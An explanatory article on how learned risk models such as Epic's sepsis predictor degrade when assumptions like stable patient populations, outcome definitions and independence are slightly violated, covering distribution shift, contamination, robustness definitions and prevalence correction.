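# Assumption stability: whether learned risk models hold up when their assumptions are slightly wrong

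## Learned risk models and the assumptions behind them

A learned risk model is a formula, fitted to records of past cases, that estimates the probability of a bad outcome for a new case. Hospitals use such models to predict which patients will develop sepsis, lenders to predict who will default, and some American courts to predict which defendants will fail to appear. The estimates depend on assumptions about how new cases relate to old ones, and in practice most of those assumptions are at least slightly false. Assumption stability is the question of how much worse a model gets when one of them is slightly false. The term is not standard, but statisticians, machine learning researchers and philosophers of science have studied the question, or parts of it, under other names.

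### Fitting and scoring a sepsis model

Sepsis is a disordered response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, an American maker of hospital record software, released a sepsis prediction model in 2018 and a second version in 2022. According to company figures reported in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were running the second version on live patients by August 2025. This version consists of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the trees before it.

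*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, built its own copy of Epic's sepsis prediction model. Epic fixed the model's structure and its list of inputs, which include age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nursing assessments and medication. The hospital group matched each input to a field in its own records and trained the model on about 250,000 adult hospital visits from January to May 2023. The finished model scores every patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes.

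Training means choosing the formula that makes the average loss small. Write X for a patient's features and Y for the outcome, 1 for sepsis and 0 for none. A loss is a number that grades one prediction against what happened. A common choice for probabilities is the log loss: −log(p) if the outcome occurs and −log(1 − p) if it does not, where p is the predicted probability. A prediction of 10% costs about 0.11 when the patient stays well and 2.30 when the patient develops sepsis. The developer would like a formula f with a low expected loss, E[loss(f(X), Y)], over all the patients it will ever meet. Nobody can compute that quantity, because nobody knows the distribution that future patients come from. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) sets out the usual way round this: minimise the average loss on the training cases instead, and assume that all cases are independent draws from one fixed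 distribution. (Textbooks call the expected loss the "risk", which invites confusion with the probability of sepsis.)

A flexible model can do well on its training cases by memorising them. Partnership on AI's *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* compares this to learning the answers to an exam by heart. Developers therefore keep some cases out of training and test the model on those, using several scores that measure different things.

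The error rate is the share of yes-or-no predictions that are wrong at a chosen alarm threshold. It is a poor measure of a model's usefulness when the outcome is rare. Partnership on AI gives the example of a model that predicts nobody will commit a violent crime. If 1% of people will, the model is right 99% of the time but useless. It helps to measure errors separately for people with and without the outcome. For a sepsis alarm, sensitivity is the share of septic patients who trigger it, and the false positive rate is the share of other patients who do.

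Lowering the threshold raises both the true positive rate and the false positive rate. The AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the first against the second, sums up this trade-off. It equals the probability that the model ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Mass General Brigham's copy had an AUROC of 0.89. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) advises scepticism about this single number. It shows two curves with equal area where, at a false positive rate below 10%, one model catches up to 80% of the true cases and the other only 50%.

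A model is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 20% of patients with a predicted sepsis risk of 20% should turn out to have sepsis. AUROC does not measure calibration. If a calibrated model's predictions were all halved, its AUROC would stay the same because the ranking of patients would not change, but every prediction would be too low by a factor of two. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) warns that poor calibration leads to systematic over- or undertreatment. Epic's score is not a probability in this sense; Dutta and colleagues note that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk.

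The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how common sepsis is. At the University of Michigan, Wong and colleagues set the alarm threshold to catch 60% of patients with sepsis, which left 83% of the other patients below it. About 4.1% of the visits they analysed involved sepsis. In 1,000 visits, the alarm would therefore go off for 25 of the 41 patients with sepsis and 163 of the 959 without it. Only 13% of the patients with an alarm would have sepsis.

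### The assumptions

Six assumptions carry most of the weight. Each of them can fail in quite ordinary ways.

1. *Future cases come from the same distribution as the training cases.* A hospital that starts taking more critically ill patients violates this. For sepsis within the next eight hours, Dutta and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care, all with one unchanged model. Move the mix of patients towards intensive care and average performance will probably drop.

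2. *Staff measure and record the features in the same way.* Rewolinski and Yu (2025), in *PCS Workflow for Veridical Data Science in the Age of AI*, work through a dataset on children with head injuries from 25 emergency departments, in which many fields use the number 92 for "not applicable". A hospital that leaves those fields blank, or an analyst who reads 92 as a quantity, would give a model different inputs for the same child.

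3. *The relations between features and outcome persist.* Suppose doctors treat quickly whenever a certain blood value looks bad. Patients with that value then do well in the records, and a model fitted to those records will rate the value as fairly harmless, which is dangerous in a hospital that treats later. *Reliable Decision Support using Counterfactual Models* (2017) tested this by fitting a conventional model under two different treatment policies. The AUROC hardly differed (0.853 and 0.832), but the two versions disagreed about the order of roughly 7 in every 100 pairs of patients, going by the reported rank correlation of 0.857. A model designed to separate out the effect of treatment gave almost the same order both times (0.998).

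4. *The recorded outcome is the one that matters.* In criminal justice, Partnership on AI observes, the data hold arrests and not crimes, and police arrest some groups far more often than others for the same conduct. Sepsis has a similar problem. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the developers of Epic's first model in effect trained it to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) relays a complaint by one of the Michigan researchers that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes. Better definitions still disagree. Among the same 198,494 visits, Dutta and colleagues counted 5,832 sepsis cases by the definition most common in research, 3,881 by a public health definition and 2,366 by one derived from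 Medicare's rules, and the AUROC came out at 0.89, 0.85 and 0.94. Even the research definition requires that somebody ordered a culture and gave antibiotics, so a septic patient whom nobody suspected counts as a patient without sepsis.

5. *Missing data are missing for the same reasons.* Epic's second model is unreliable in the first hour of a visit if no complete blood count is available, and the company advises discarding those scores. Hospitals differ in how fast they can draw and run the test. Wong and colleagues had to exclude 9.8% of septic visits for this reason at Emory Healthcare in Georgia and 30.1% at Michigan. A gap can also change its meaning. Mass General Brigham replaced blank oxygen entries with "room air", which is sensible where nurses skip the field for patients who breathe unaided, and wrong where a blank means that nobody wrote down the oxygen mask.

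6. *Cases are independent of one another.* A model that produces a score every 15 minutes yields long runs of near-duplicates. The median patient had 93 scores at Michigan and 11 at MetroHealth in Cleveland. Anyone who treats each score as a separate case will overstate how much evidence there is, and will give long-staying patients most of the weight. Michigan's AUROC was 0.82 when each visit counted once and 0.72 when each score counted, over the whole hospital stay. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* complains that most studies of such models lack a comprehensive approach to validating them, and many evaluate only per patient.

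### Why a good held-out score checks so little

Held-out cases come from the same source as the training cases. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021) point out in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* that the standard tools, cross-validation (repeatedly splitting one dataset) and the bootstrap (repeatedly resampling it), both assume that training and test data share a distribution, which is the assumption in doubt.

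A random split of one hospital's records is a weak test of most of these assumptions, because both halves were produced in the same way. If the database records "not applicable" as 92, it does so in both halves. The patients in both halves had the same doctors, laboratory and delays. If the outcome is a billing code, the model is also tested against billing codes, so it will score well if it reproduces the hospital's billing habits. Calibration looks better than it should for the same reason. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* treats calibration as less important at this stage, since development and test target exactly the same population. Independence is a partial exception, because a developer can put all of a patient's scores on one side of the split. If a careless split puts them on both sides, the model is tested on near-copies of its training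 cases.

A held-out score is good evidence that the model has not merely memorised its training cases, but almost no evidence about its other assumptions. A test on later patients checks somewhat more. Dutta and colleagues scored their model on visits from March to August 2024, about a year after the training period, so any drift over that year could have shown up in the result. The hospitals and their record system had not changed. External validation tests the finished model on data from a place or period that played no part in building it, and it checks more when the place changes too. It is not yet routine. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a 2026 review of models for sepsis in intensive care, found that fewer than half of the studies reported an external validation and that many had reused the same public databases.

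A model with a good held-out score can still perform well elsewhere. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 for the second version of its sepsis model at three sites, and Wong and colleagues found 0.82 to 0.92 at four others, each of which had first tuned the model to its own past patients. The model ranked patients well at these sites, but the cut-off needed to catch 60% of septic patients was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off, it would have missed more of its septic patients, and no AUROC would have shown this.

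### Three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, meaning that the joint distribution P(X, Y) of inputs and outcomes changes. Since P(X, Y) can be written as P(X) × P(Y|X) or as P(Y) × P(X|Y), a shift can be described by which factor changed.

- **Covariate shift:** P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. The hospital admits older patients, but a patient with given features runs the same risk as before.
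- **Label shift:** P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same. Sepsis becomes rarer, but septic patients look as they always did, and so do the others.
- **Concept shift:** P(Y|X) changes. Patients with the same features now run a different risk, perhaps because doctors treat them differently.

Covariate shift does not harm the calibration of a model that estimates risks correctly, but it can lower the model's AUROC. At Mass General Brigham, AUROC was 0.89 over all visits but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. One likely reason is that this group excludes the many people who went home the same day, who are easy to tell apart from septic patients.

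Under label shift, by contrast, sensitivity, the false positive rate and AUROC stay the same, but the share of alarms that are correct changes. If sepsis at Michigan became half as common and nothing else changed, that share would fall from 13% to about 7%. The predicted probabilities also become wrong, because by Bayes' rule label shift multiplies every patient's odds of sepsis by the same factor. Here the factor is about one half, so a true risk of 20% becomes about 11%. Strictly, label shift therefore also changes P(Y|X), but it is much easier to correct than other concept shifts because one number describes the whole change.

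Real changes are often narrower than any of the three. Subbaswamy and colleagues describe clinicians who start ordering a test more or less often for the same kinds of patients. The patient population stays fixed, but P(test order | age, patient history), one piece of the distribution of X, changes. Treating this as a general covariate shift can mislead. When they searched for the worst covariate shift for a real diagnostic model, the result had a quite different age distribution from the actual patients, even though a change in test ordering doesn't affect patients' ages.

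### The question behind the term

The oldest clear statement of the problem comes from physics, and *The Principle of Stability* (Fletcher, 2020) traces it to Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher of the early twentieth century. Duhem argued that a mathematical deduction is of no use to a physicist until someone has shown that its conclusion "remains approximately exact" when its premise "is only approximately true". A thermometer accurate to 0.2°C cannot distinguish 10°C from 9.99°C, so a prediction that holds at one temperature and fails at the other is useless to a physicist relying on that thermometer. Duhem also described a case that better instruments would not fix, in which a particle slides on a certain curved surface and arbitrarily small differences at the start determine whether it stays nearby forever or flies off to infinity.

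We might assume that next year's patients will resemble last year's and conclude that a risk model's alarm will catch 60% of sepsis cases. Assumption stability concerns how much that 60% changes if the patients differ slightly. The answer depends on which assumption is wrong, by how much, and which score we use to judge the model, as the Epic thresholds illustrate.

Machine learning researchers would mostly call assumption stability "robustness", but Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, found that the word is used with several meanings. Two other related concepts go by the name "stability". In one of them, the framework that Rewolinski and Yu present, a result is stable if it survives reasonable changes to the data and to the analyst's choices. This concept is broader and covers things that the list of assumptions can miss. For example, when Berkeley students each cleaned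 the same medical dataset with a clinician's guidance, their different choices changed the resulting models' performance about as much as randomly resampling the patients did.

Assumption stability differs from algorithmic stability. *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance* (2024) explains that algorithmic stability means a fitted model should not change greatly when the training data change slightly. Removing any one patient from the training data might barely change a sepsis model's formula, yet the model could still do badly at another hospital where blood counts arrive two hours later.

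## What counts as stable under a small violation

Duhem wanted a conclusion to stay roughly true when its premise is only roughly true, and statisticians came to want something similar. In 1979 the British statistician George Box defined robustness as the property that makes a procedure's answers "insensitive to departures, of a kind which occur in practice, from ideal assumptions". Prakash R, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) quote this definition in *Assessing robustness of machine learning models using covariate perturbations* and think that Box was probably the first to discuss the robustness of models. The limit to departures that occur in practice matters because no model withstands every departure. Freiesleben and Grote point to the "no free lunch" theorems of learning theory, which imply that every model does worse on some distribution of future cases. Box's definition does not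 specify how large a departure may be or how far the answers may move.

### Contaminated data

Peter Huber, a Swiss statistician, had given "slightly wrong" a size in 1964. Let P be the distribution we assume. In Huber's contamination model the data really come from

(1 − ε)P + εQ,

where ε is a small number and Q can be any distribution at all. With ε = 0.05, 95% of patients are as we assumed and the other 5% come from somewhere we know nothing about. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, describes Huber's article as the founding paper of a "stability theory of statistical procedures", so the word "stability" has some precedent in this sense.

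Huber studied how to estimate the centre of a set of measurements. The usual estimate, the mean, is fragile. Suppose measurement errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, except that one measurement in a hundred comes from a bad instrument with a standard deviation of 10. The variance of a single measurement is then 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.99, so the mean needs about twice as much data to reach the same precision. The median's variance barely changes, rising in large samples from 1.57 to 1.60 times that of a mean of clean data. But the median is less precise than the mean on clean data, so choosing it for stability means giving up some precision. Huber's own estimator is a compromise that penalises small errors by their square, as the mean does, and large errors only in proportion to their size, as the median does.

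The influence function describes what a tiny amount of contamination at one value x does to an estimate T:

IF(x) = lim (ε → 0) [T((1 − ε)P + εδₓ) − T(P)] / ε,

where δₓ is the distribution that always produces x. For the mean this works out as x minus the mean, which grows without limit as x moves away. For the median it stays bounded, since it only matters on which side of the median x falls.

The breakdown point is the smallest share of bad data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far. Suppose five blood counts took 20, 30, 50, 60 and 90 minutes. The mean and the median are both 50. If a clerk types 9,000 instead of 90, the mean becomes 1,832 and the median is still 50. One wrong value is enough to move the mean arbitrarily far, so its breakdown point approaches 0 as the sample grows. The median's breakdown point is one half, because the median stays within the range of the good values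 as long as they are in the majority.

### What 5% contamination does to a model's scores

Contamination can enter a risk model's training data, where it changes the formula, or the stream of patients the model meets later, where the formula stays fixed and only its performance changes. The arithmetic is easy for later patients. Expected loss is an average, so with R(P) for the expected loss on distribution P, the loss under contamination is

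(1 − ε) × R(P) + ε × R(Q).

Suppose a model is wrong about 10% of patients, and 5% of its future patients come from an unknown distribution Q. At worst, the model is wrong about every patient from Q, so its overall error rate is at most 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 100% = 14.5%.

Log loss has no such upper limit. If a model gives an outcome a probability of 0.000001 and the outcome occurs, the loss is −log(0.000001) = 13.8. If this happens for 1% of patients, it adds about 0.14 to the average. A model that ignored the features and gave every patient at the University of Michigan the overall sepsis rate of 4.1% would have an average log loss of 0.17, so a model that predicted 99% of patients perfectly and made this mistake on the rest would be only slightly better.

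The influence function gives the same result in general form, since a case's influence on the average loss is its own loss minus the average. This influence can never exceed 1 for the error rate, but it has no upper limit for log loss. A developer can cap log loss by rounding predictions below 0.1% up to 0.1% and those above 99.9% down to 99.9%. The largest possible loss is then 6.9, so 1% contamination adds at most 0.07 to the average. However, patients whose risk really is below 0.1% get predictions that are slightly too high.

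A score that cannot exceed 1 may still change a lot under slight contamination if it is computed on a small group. The Michigan sepsis alarm caught 60% of septic patients, who made up 4.1% of visits. Suppose 5% of future visits are contaminated, and all of these are septic patients whom the alarm misses. Then 1,000 visits will include these 50 patients and about 39 septic patients of the familiar kind. The alarm will catch 23 of the 89, so its sensitivity falls from 60% to 26%. This Q is extreme, since 5% contamination more than doubles the sepsis rate, but even 1% would lower sensitivity to 48%.

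### Three things to name

Freiesleben and Grote propose a definition that copes with these differences. It needs a robustness target, which is the thing that should stay the same, a modifier, which is the thing that changes, and a tolerance, which is the acceptable amount of change in the target. The modifier comes with a domain, the range of changes under consideration. In symbols, a target T is robust to a modifier M over a domain D with tolerance α if

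d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α for every m in D.

Here d is a distance between values of the target, and do(M = m) means setting the modifier to m rather than observing that value. Nobody has to make the change, as long as the target would stay within the tolerance if someone did.

"This sepsis model is stable" means nothing until someone has named the change, the target and the tolerance. With 5% contamination as the change and a tolerance of five percentage points, every model is stable if the target is the error rate, because 5% of patients cannot raise it by more than five points. But the Michigan alarm fails badly if the target is sensitivity, which can fall by 34 points. The right tolerance depends on the use. Freiesleben and Grote would allow a much smaller tolerance for a clinical model than for a filter for emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

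Their definition gives a yes or a no, and unless one chooses d with care it counts an improvement as a change like any other. For a risk model it is more useful to have a quantity that grows only when performance worsens. Let R(f, P) be the expected loss of model f on distribution P, and let 𝒬(δ) be the set of distributions that break one named assumption by at most δ and respect the others. Then

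W(δ) = the largest value of R(f, Q) − R(f, P) over all Q in 𝒬(δ)

is the worst rise in loss that a violation of size δ can cause. The model is stable at δ if W(δ) is within the tolerance. In the error-rate example W(0.05) is 0.045. (One can also run the calculation backwards and look for the smallest δ at which the loss passes a limit.)

The choice of 𝒬(δ) matters as much as the size of δ. If the assumption in doubt is that the mix of patients stays the same, 𝒬(δ) contains only covariate shifts, which change P(X) but not P(Y|X). This excludes many of the more harmful shifts, so W(δ) can only shrink or stay the same. The smaller value is useful only if P(Y|X) does in fact stay the same.

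Taking the largest value is also a choice. Freiesleben and Grote contrast robustness with uncertainty quantification, which weights each scenario by its probability. One very unlikely scenario inside the domain is enough to break robustness, but it may barely change an uncertainty estimate. A hospital that finds the worst case absurd can narrow the domain to exclude it, but it needs a reason to do so. Freiesleben and Grote argue against simply using probabilities because, for many changes, such as a change in the population where a hospital uses the model, nobody has the information to assign them. This seems right for most hospitals.

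### Ideas that are easy to confuse with it

Generalisation is performance on new cases from the training distribution. A held-out score measures this, but does not measure W(δ) for any δ above zero. Freiesleben and Grote treat generalisation as a precondition for stability, because there is little point in finding out how well a bad performance holds up. Some researchers use the term "out-of-distribution generalisation", which is closer to stability, but Freiesleben and Grote object that it does not specify which distribution the model should cope with or how large a drop in performance would count as failure.

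Adversarial robustness is stability against changes that an opponent chooses. An attacker might add imperceptible noise to a photograph of a harmless mole and make a classifier label it malignant with high confidence. Contamination can change a few cases by any amount, whereas this kind of attack can change every case, but only slightly. Contaminating 5% of cases cannot raise a 10% error rate above 14.5%, but an attacker who can alter every image might raise it to nearly 100%.

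Algorithmic stability is a property of the fitting procedure. Let A(S) be the model that procedure A produces from a training set S, and let A(S∖i) be the model it produces after someone drops case i. A common version, uniform stability, requires a number β such that

|loss(A(S), z) − loss(A(S∖i), z)| ≤ β

for every training set of a given size, every i and every new case z. Theorists like this property because a small β keeps the average training loss close to the expected loss on new cases from the same distribution. It therefore supports generalisation. (Whether anyone can verify it for a complicated procedure is a separate matter.) Consider a procedure that gives every patient the sepsis rate of the training set. If the training set has 1,000 visits, 41 of them with sepsis, dropping one septic patient moves the prediction from 4.1% to 4.0%. The procedure is about as steady as one could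 wish, yet in a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis its prediction would be off by six points.

Dropping one case is a very small change to the training data. Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, looked at what happens when the whole training set could have been different. They simulated a population in which half of all people have the outcome and a single feature determines the risk. They then drew 1,000 training sets of 100 people each, added ten irrelevant features, fitted a model to each set and applied all 1,000 models to the same 100,000 people. Riley and Collins distinguish four levels at which such models can agree or disagree:

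- *The mean.* 95% of the models put the average risk between 0.42 and 0.58, where the truth was 0.5.
- *The distribution.* The spread of predicted risks differed noticeably between models, and their calibration differed too.
- *Subgroups.* Among people with low values of the one useful feature, the average predicted risk lay mostly between 0.1 and 0.3, depending on the model.
- *Individuals.* For one person with a true risk of about 0.5, the predictions ran from 0.14 to 0.85.

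Larger training sets help, but they stabilize the mean and the calibration curves sooner than the predictions for individuals. With 385 people, the minimum that Riley and Collins recommend for this example, the mean and the curves were stable while individual predictions still varied a great deal. A real developer has only one dataset, so Riley and Collins suggest using a bootstrap, which involves resampling the training cases at least 200 times, repeating the entire fitting process each time, and comparing every person's new predictions with the original one. They tried this on records of heart attack patients, predicting death within 30 days. With 40,830 patients in the training data, the new predictions differed from the original ones by 0.27 percentage points on average. With 300 patients, the average difference was 3 points, and for someone with an original prediction of 50%, the new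 ones ranged from 10% to 80%.

Some of this variation occurs without new data. In *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, Miller and Blume (2026) retrained models 100 times on the same simulated cases and changed only the random seed, which sets a neural network's starting weights and the order in which it processes cases. With 500 training cases, and for people whose true risk was between 40% and 50%, the middle 95% of the larger network's predictions spanned 14 percentage points. When they drew new training cases each time, the span was 49 points. For a plain logistic regression, the span was 0 points when only the seed changed and 26 points with new training cases. Yet the two kinds of model had nearly the same average log loss, about 0.54 and 0.52. The seed's effect on the network was little more than a quarter as large as that of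 new data, though Miller and Blume call the two effects comparable. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports the same general pattern in medical AI, where seemingly trivial differences in training changed individual patients' predictions while overall performance stayed statistically indistinguishable.

Whether variation in the predictions matters to a patient depends on whether the target is the stated risk or the treatment decision. In the heart attack data, Miller and Blume used a treatment threshold of about 7%, and the network's predictions varied most for patients well above it. Many of those variations would have changed the stated risk but not the decision.

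These experiments varied only the sample or the seed and kept the population the same, so none of them violated an assumption about future patients. More data from the same source removes much of this instability but does not correct a wrong assumption about the source. The two problems can be confused in practice, because a small training set can leave a model badly calibrated before any shift has occurred, and an evaluator who sees poor calibration at a new site could easily attribute it to the site.

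### Levins and the intersection of lies

Philosophers of science use "robustness analysis" to mean varying the model while keeping the world it describes fixed. The population biologist Richard Levins described the method in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), which recommends treating one problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. Levins wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", meaning that if the models all lead to similar results, the result doesn't depend much on any one simplification.

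*Robustness analysis* (Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen, 2023) illustrates the practice with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Schelling placed two groups at random on a checkerboard and let individuals move if too few of their neighbours belonged to their own group. Homogeneous blocks formed even when everyone was content with a third of their neighbours being from their own group. A modeller can check whether the blocks still form after changing the size of the board or the number of people, replacing the rule for moving, or rebuilding the model in a different mathematical framework.

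Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, objected to the word "independent". They argued that rival models of the same thing cannot be logically independent, since if one is true the others are false. Such models must also share some assumptions to be models of the same thing, so their agreement may reflect "something common among the frameworks" and nothing about the world. Bycroft (2010), in *Going Outside the Model*, reports their verdict that robustness lacks a proper definition.

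In the reply that Houkes and colleagues find most powerful, agreement between models doesn't confirm a result by itself, but it can show that the result doesn't depend on one particular dubious assumption. That should raise our confidence in the result, provided that the models' shared assumptions have empirical support and their differing assumptions don't all distort the result in the same way. Levins may never have wanted more than this, since according to *Socio-ecological webs and sites of sociality*, he did not propose the method as a guarantee of truth.

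The objection has force for risk models. Suppose a hospital fits a logistic regression, a random forest and a neural network to the same records, and all three put a patient at high risk. Their agreement is some evidence that the prediction isn't a quirk of one type of formula, but no evidence that the billing codes all three learned from are reliable. Levins's method can test an assumption only if the models differ on it, so to test the outcome definition the hospital would have to fit models to different definitions of sepsis. That would show how much the predictions depend on the definition, but not which definition is right.

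### Hard cases

A model that gives every patient a sepsis risk of 4.1% has an AUROC of 0.5 in every population, so by that score it is perfectly stable but useless. The definition correctly counts it as stable because its ranking doesn't get worse, so stability alone doesn't measure quality. Prakash R and colleagues similarly argue that a model should give steady predictions under small changes to its features, but that if even large changes to important features don't affect its predictions, the model is flat and may be underfit. One remedy is to report the starting performance alongside stability. Another is to set the limit on the loss itself rather than on its rise, in which case the constant model can fail before anything shifts. The constant model is also stable only by some scores. If sepsis became twice as common, its average log loss would rise from 0.17 to 0.30.

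A stable average can also hide a group for whom the model has stopped working. Suppose 5% of a hospital's patients are on dialysis, and a change in laboratory practice makes the model wrong about all of them, where it used to be wrong about 10%. The overall error rate rises from 10% to 14.5%. This is the ceiling from the contamination example, where it seemed reassuring because the 5% were not an identified group. If errors among everyone else fell to 5.3% at the same time, the overall rate would not change. Riley and Collins warn about the same kind of masking in their own summary measure, which averages over people, so they plot it person by person. Making the subgroup's performance the target avoids the problem, but only if somebody thinks to consider that subgroup.

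A violation can be small by one distance and large by another, so the choice of distance can change which of two violations counts as larger. Suppose that at one hospital 1% of body temperatures arrive in Fahrenheit, so that 37.0 becomes 98.6. At another hospital, new thermometers read 0.1°C too high for everyone. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. It is 0.01 for the Fahrenheit error and 0.07 for the thermometer error, if temperatures are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 0.6°C. Wasserstein distance is the smallest average amount by which one must move the values to turn one distribution into the other. It is 0.62 for the Fahrenheit error and 0.1 for the thermometer error.

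Which distance measure is the better guide depends partly on the model. Suppose a logistic regression adds 0.5 to the log-odds of sepsis for every extra degree. Recording 37°C as 98.6 then adds 30.8, which raises a predicted risk of 4.1% to near certainty and adds about 28 to the log loss if the patient is well. If this happens to 1% of patients, the average loss rises by roughly 0.28, far more than the constant model's entire loss. A model built from decision trees might only split on whether the temperature is above 38.5, in which case 98.6 would have the same effect as an ordinary fever. Total variation distance gives a fair idea of the damage to the tree model but is badly misleading for the logistic regression.

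Scaling each change to the spread of its feature solves part of this problem. Prakash R and colleagues add random noise to each numeric feature in proportion to its standard deviation, so that a "budget" of 2% almost never moves a value by more than 6% of a standard deviation. But features are also correlated, so a small rise in both inflation and unemployment might be modest for each and still make an unusual combination. Prakash R and colleagues therefore preserve the correlations in the data when they draw the noise. Categories are harder to handle because they have no built-in distance. A change from foggy to rainy weather seems smaller than one from foggy to sunny, but a model's input contains only the labels, so somebody has to decide how far apart they are.

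## How changes in population and practice break a model

A very small model is enough to show what each kind of distribution shift does to ranking, calibration and alarms.

Suppose a model sorts patients into two groups and raises an alarm for the high-risk group. At the hospital that built it, 10% of patients have the disease. The alarm has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, so among 1,000 patients it goes off for 80 of the 100 who are ill and 90 of the 900 who are well. Of the 170 patients in the high-risk group, 80 are ill, and the model correctly gives everyone in that group a risk of 47%. In the low-risk group, 20 of 830 patients are ill, a risk of 2.4%. The AUROC is 0.85, counting ties as half.

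### One alarm under three shifts

**Label shift.** The disease becomes rarer, so that only 2% of patients, or 20 in 1,000, have it. The alarm goes off for 16 of those 20 and for 98 of the 980 who are well, so only 16 of 114 alarms (14%) are correct. Sensitivity and specificity have not changed, so the AUROC is still 0.85. But the model still predicts a 47% risk for the patients who trigger the alarm, when their real risk is 14%. If the hospital treats everyone with a predicted risk above 30%, it now treats people whose real risk is less than half that threshold.

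**Covariate shift.** The hospital starts using the model on a ward where 60% of patients belong to the high-risk group, up from 17%. The risk within each group is the same as before, so every predicted risk is still correct, and 47% of alarms are still correct. But there are far more alarms, 600 per 1,000 patients. The alarm catches 97% of the ill patients but also goes off for 45% of the well ones. The AUROC falls to 0.76 because many more of the well patients now resemble the ill ones.

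In an example of **concept shift**, doctors begin to treat the high-risk group early, and its risk falls from 47% to 20%. The model still raises 170 alarms, but only 34 are correct. Sensitivity drops to 63% because patients without an alarm now make up a larger share of those who are ill. The AUROC is 0.74, and the predicted risk for the high-risk group is more than twice the actual risk.

| | AUROC | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Alarms per 1,000 | Alarms correct | Predictions right? |
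|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original hospital | 0.85 | 80% | 10% | 170 | 47% | yes |
| Label shift | 0.85 | 80% | 10% | 114 | 14% | no |
| Covariate shift | 0.76 | 97% | 45% | 600 | 47% | yes |
| Concept shift | 0.74 | 63% | 14% | 170 | 20% | no |

The AUROC alone is misleading in two of the three cases. It doesn't change under the label shift, even though the high-risk prediction is off by a factor of three. It falls almost as far under the covariate shift as under the concept shift, even though no prediction is wrong under the covariate shift.

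### Correcting for a new prevalence

Label shift is the easiest of the three to repair. Write π for the old prevalence, π′ for the new one, p for the model's prediction and p′ for the corrected prediction. Bayes' rule gives

p′/(1 − p′) = p/(1 − p) × [π′/(1 − π′)] ÷ [π/(1 − π)].

Dividing a patient's predicted odds by the old odds of disease gives the likelihood ratio, P(X|Y = 1)/P(X|Y = 0), which measures how much more common the patient's features are among ill patients than among well ones. Label shift doesn't change this ratio, so multiplying it by the new odds of disease gives the patient's correct new odds. In the example, the odds in the high-risk group were 80 to 90. Multiplying them by 9/49, the new odds of disease divided by the old, gives 16 to 98, a risk of 14%. The hospital could instead keep the old predictions and change its threshold. To treat at a true risk of 30%, it would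 set the cut-off at 70% on the old scale.

The correction works if the original predictions were calibrated, the hospital knows the new prevalence, and P(X|Y) is unchanged. The last condition is plausible when a disease causes much the same symptoms everywhere and only its frequency varies, for example with the season. It fails if a hospital sees more of the disease because it takes referrals, since its patients without the disease will also be sicker than those elsewhere.

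Sepsis data suggest that the assumption of pure label shift often fails. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues broke the results down by the urgency that nurses assigned on arrival. The sepsis rate rose from 0.1% in the "less urgent" group to 18.2% in the "immediate" group, and the AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.74. Under pure label shift, the AUROC would have been the same in every group.

Prevalence alone can be a misleading guide to how many alarms are correct, as it was in the health systems that Wong and colleagues studied. MetroHealth had less than half as much sepsis as Michigan (1.8% of analysed visits against 4.1%). With Michigan's specificity of 83%, only about 6% of patients with an alarm at MetroHealth would have had sepsis. The actual figure was 20%, higher than Michigan's 13%, because specificity at MetroHealth was 96%. The comparison isn't clean, because each site had its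 own tuned version and threshold. But short visits probably account for part of the gap, as they did at Mass General Brigham. The median stay was 0.2 days at MetroHealth and 0.9 at Michigan.

Lu, Li and Evans (2025), in *Assessing generalizability of a dengue classifier across multiple datasets*, tested the correction on dengue, a mosquito-borne fever that is hard to tell from other fevers in its first days. They used five public datasets, from Vietnam, Indonesia, the Philippines, Thailand and Malaysia, in which the share of patients with dengue ranged from 16% to 61%. On each dataset they fitted a logistic regression with three features (age, white blood cell count and platelet count) and applied it unchanged to the others. The Thai data contain blood counts from two days, which brings the total to 28 pairs of training and test data.

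The raw predictions tended to be poorly calibrated, especially where prevalence differed. When Lu and colleagues corrected them using the true prevalence in the test data, the log loss fell in 20 of the 28 pairs. The correction didn't help in the other eight, so the patients in those pairs must have differed in more than dengue prevalence.

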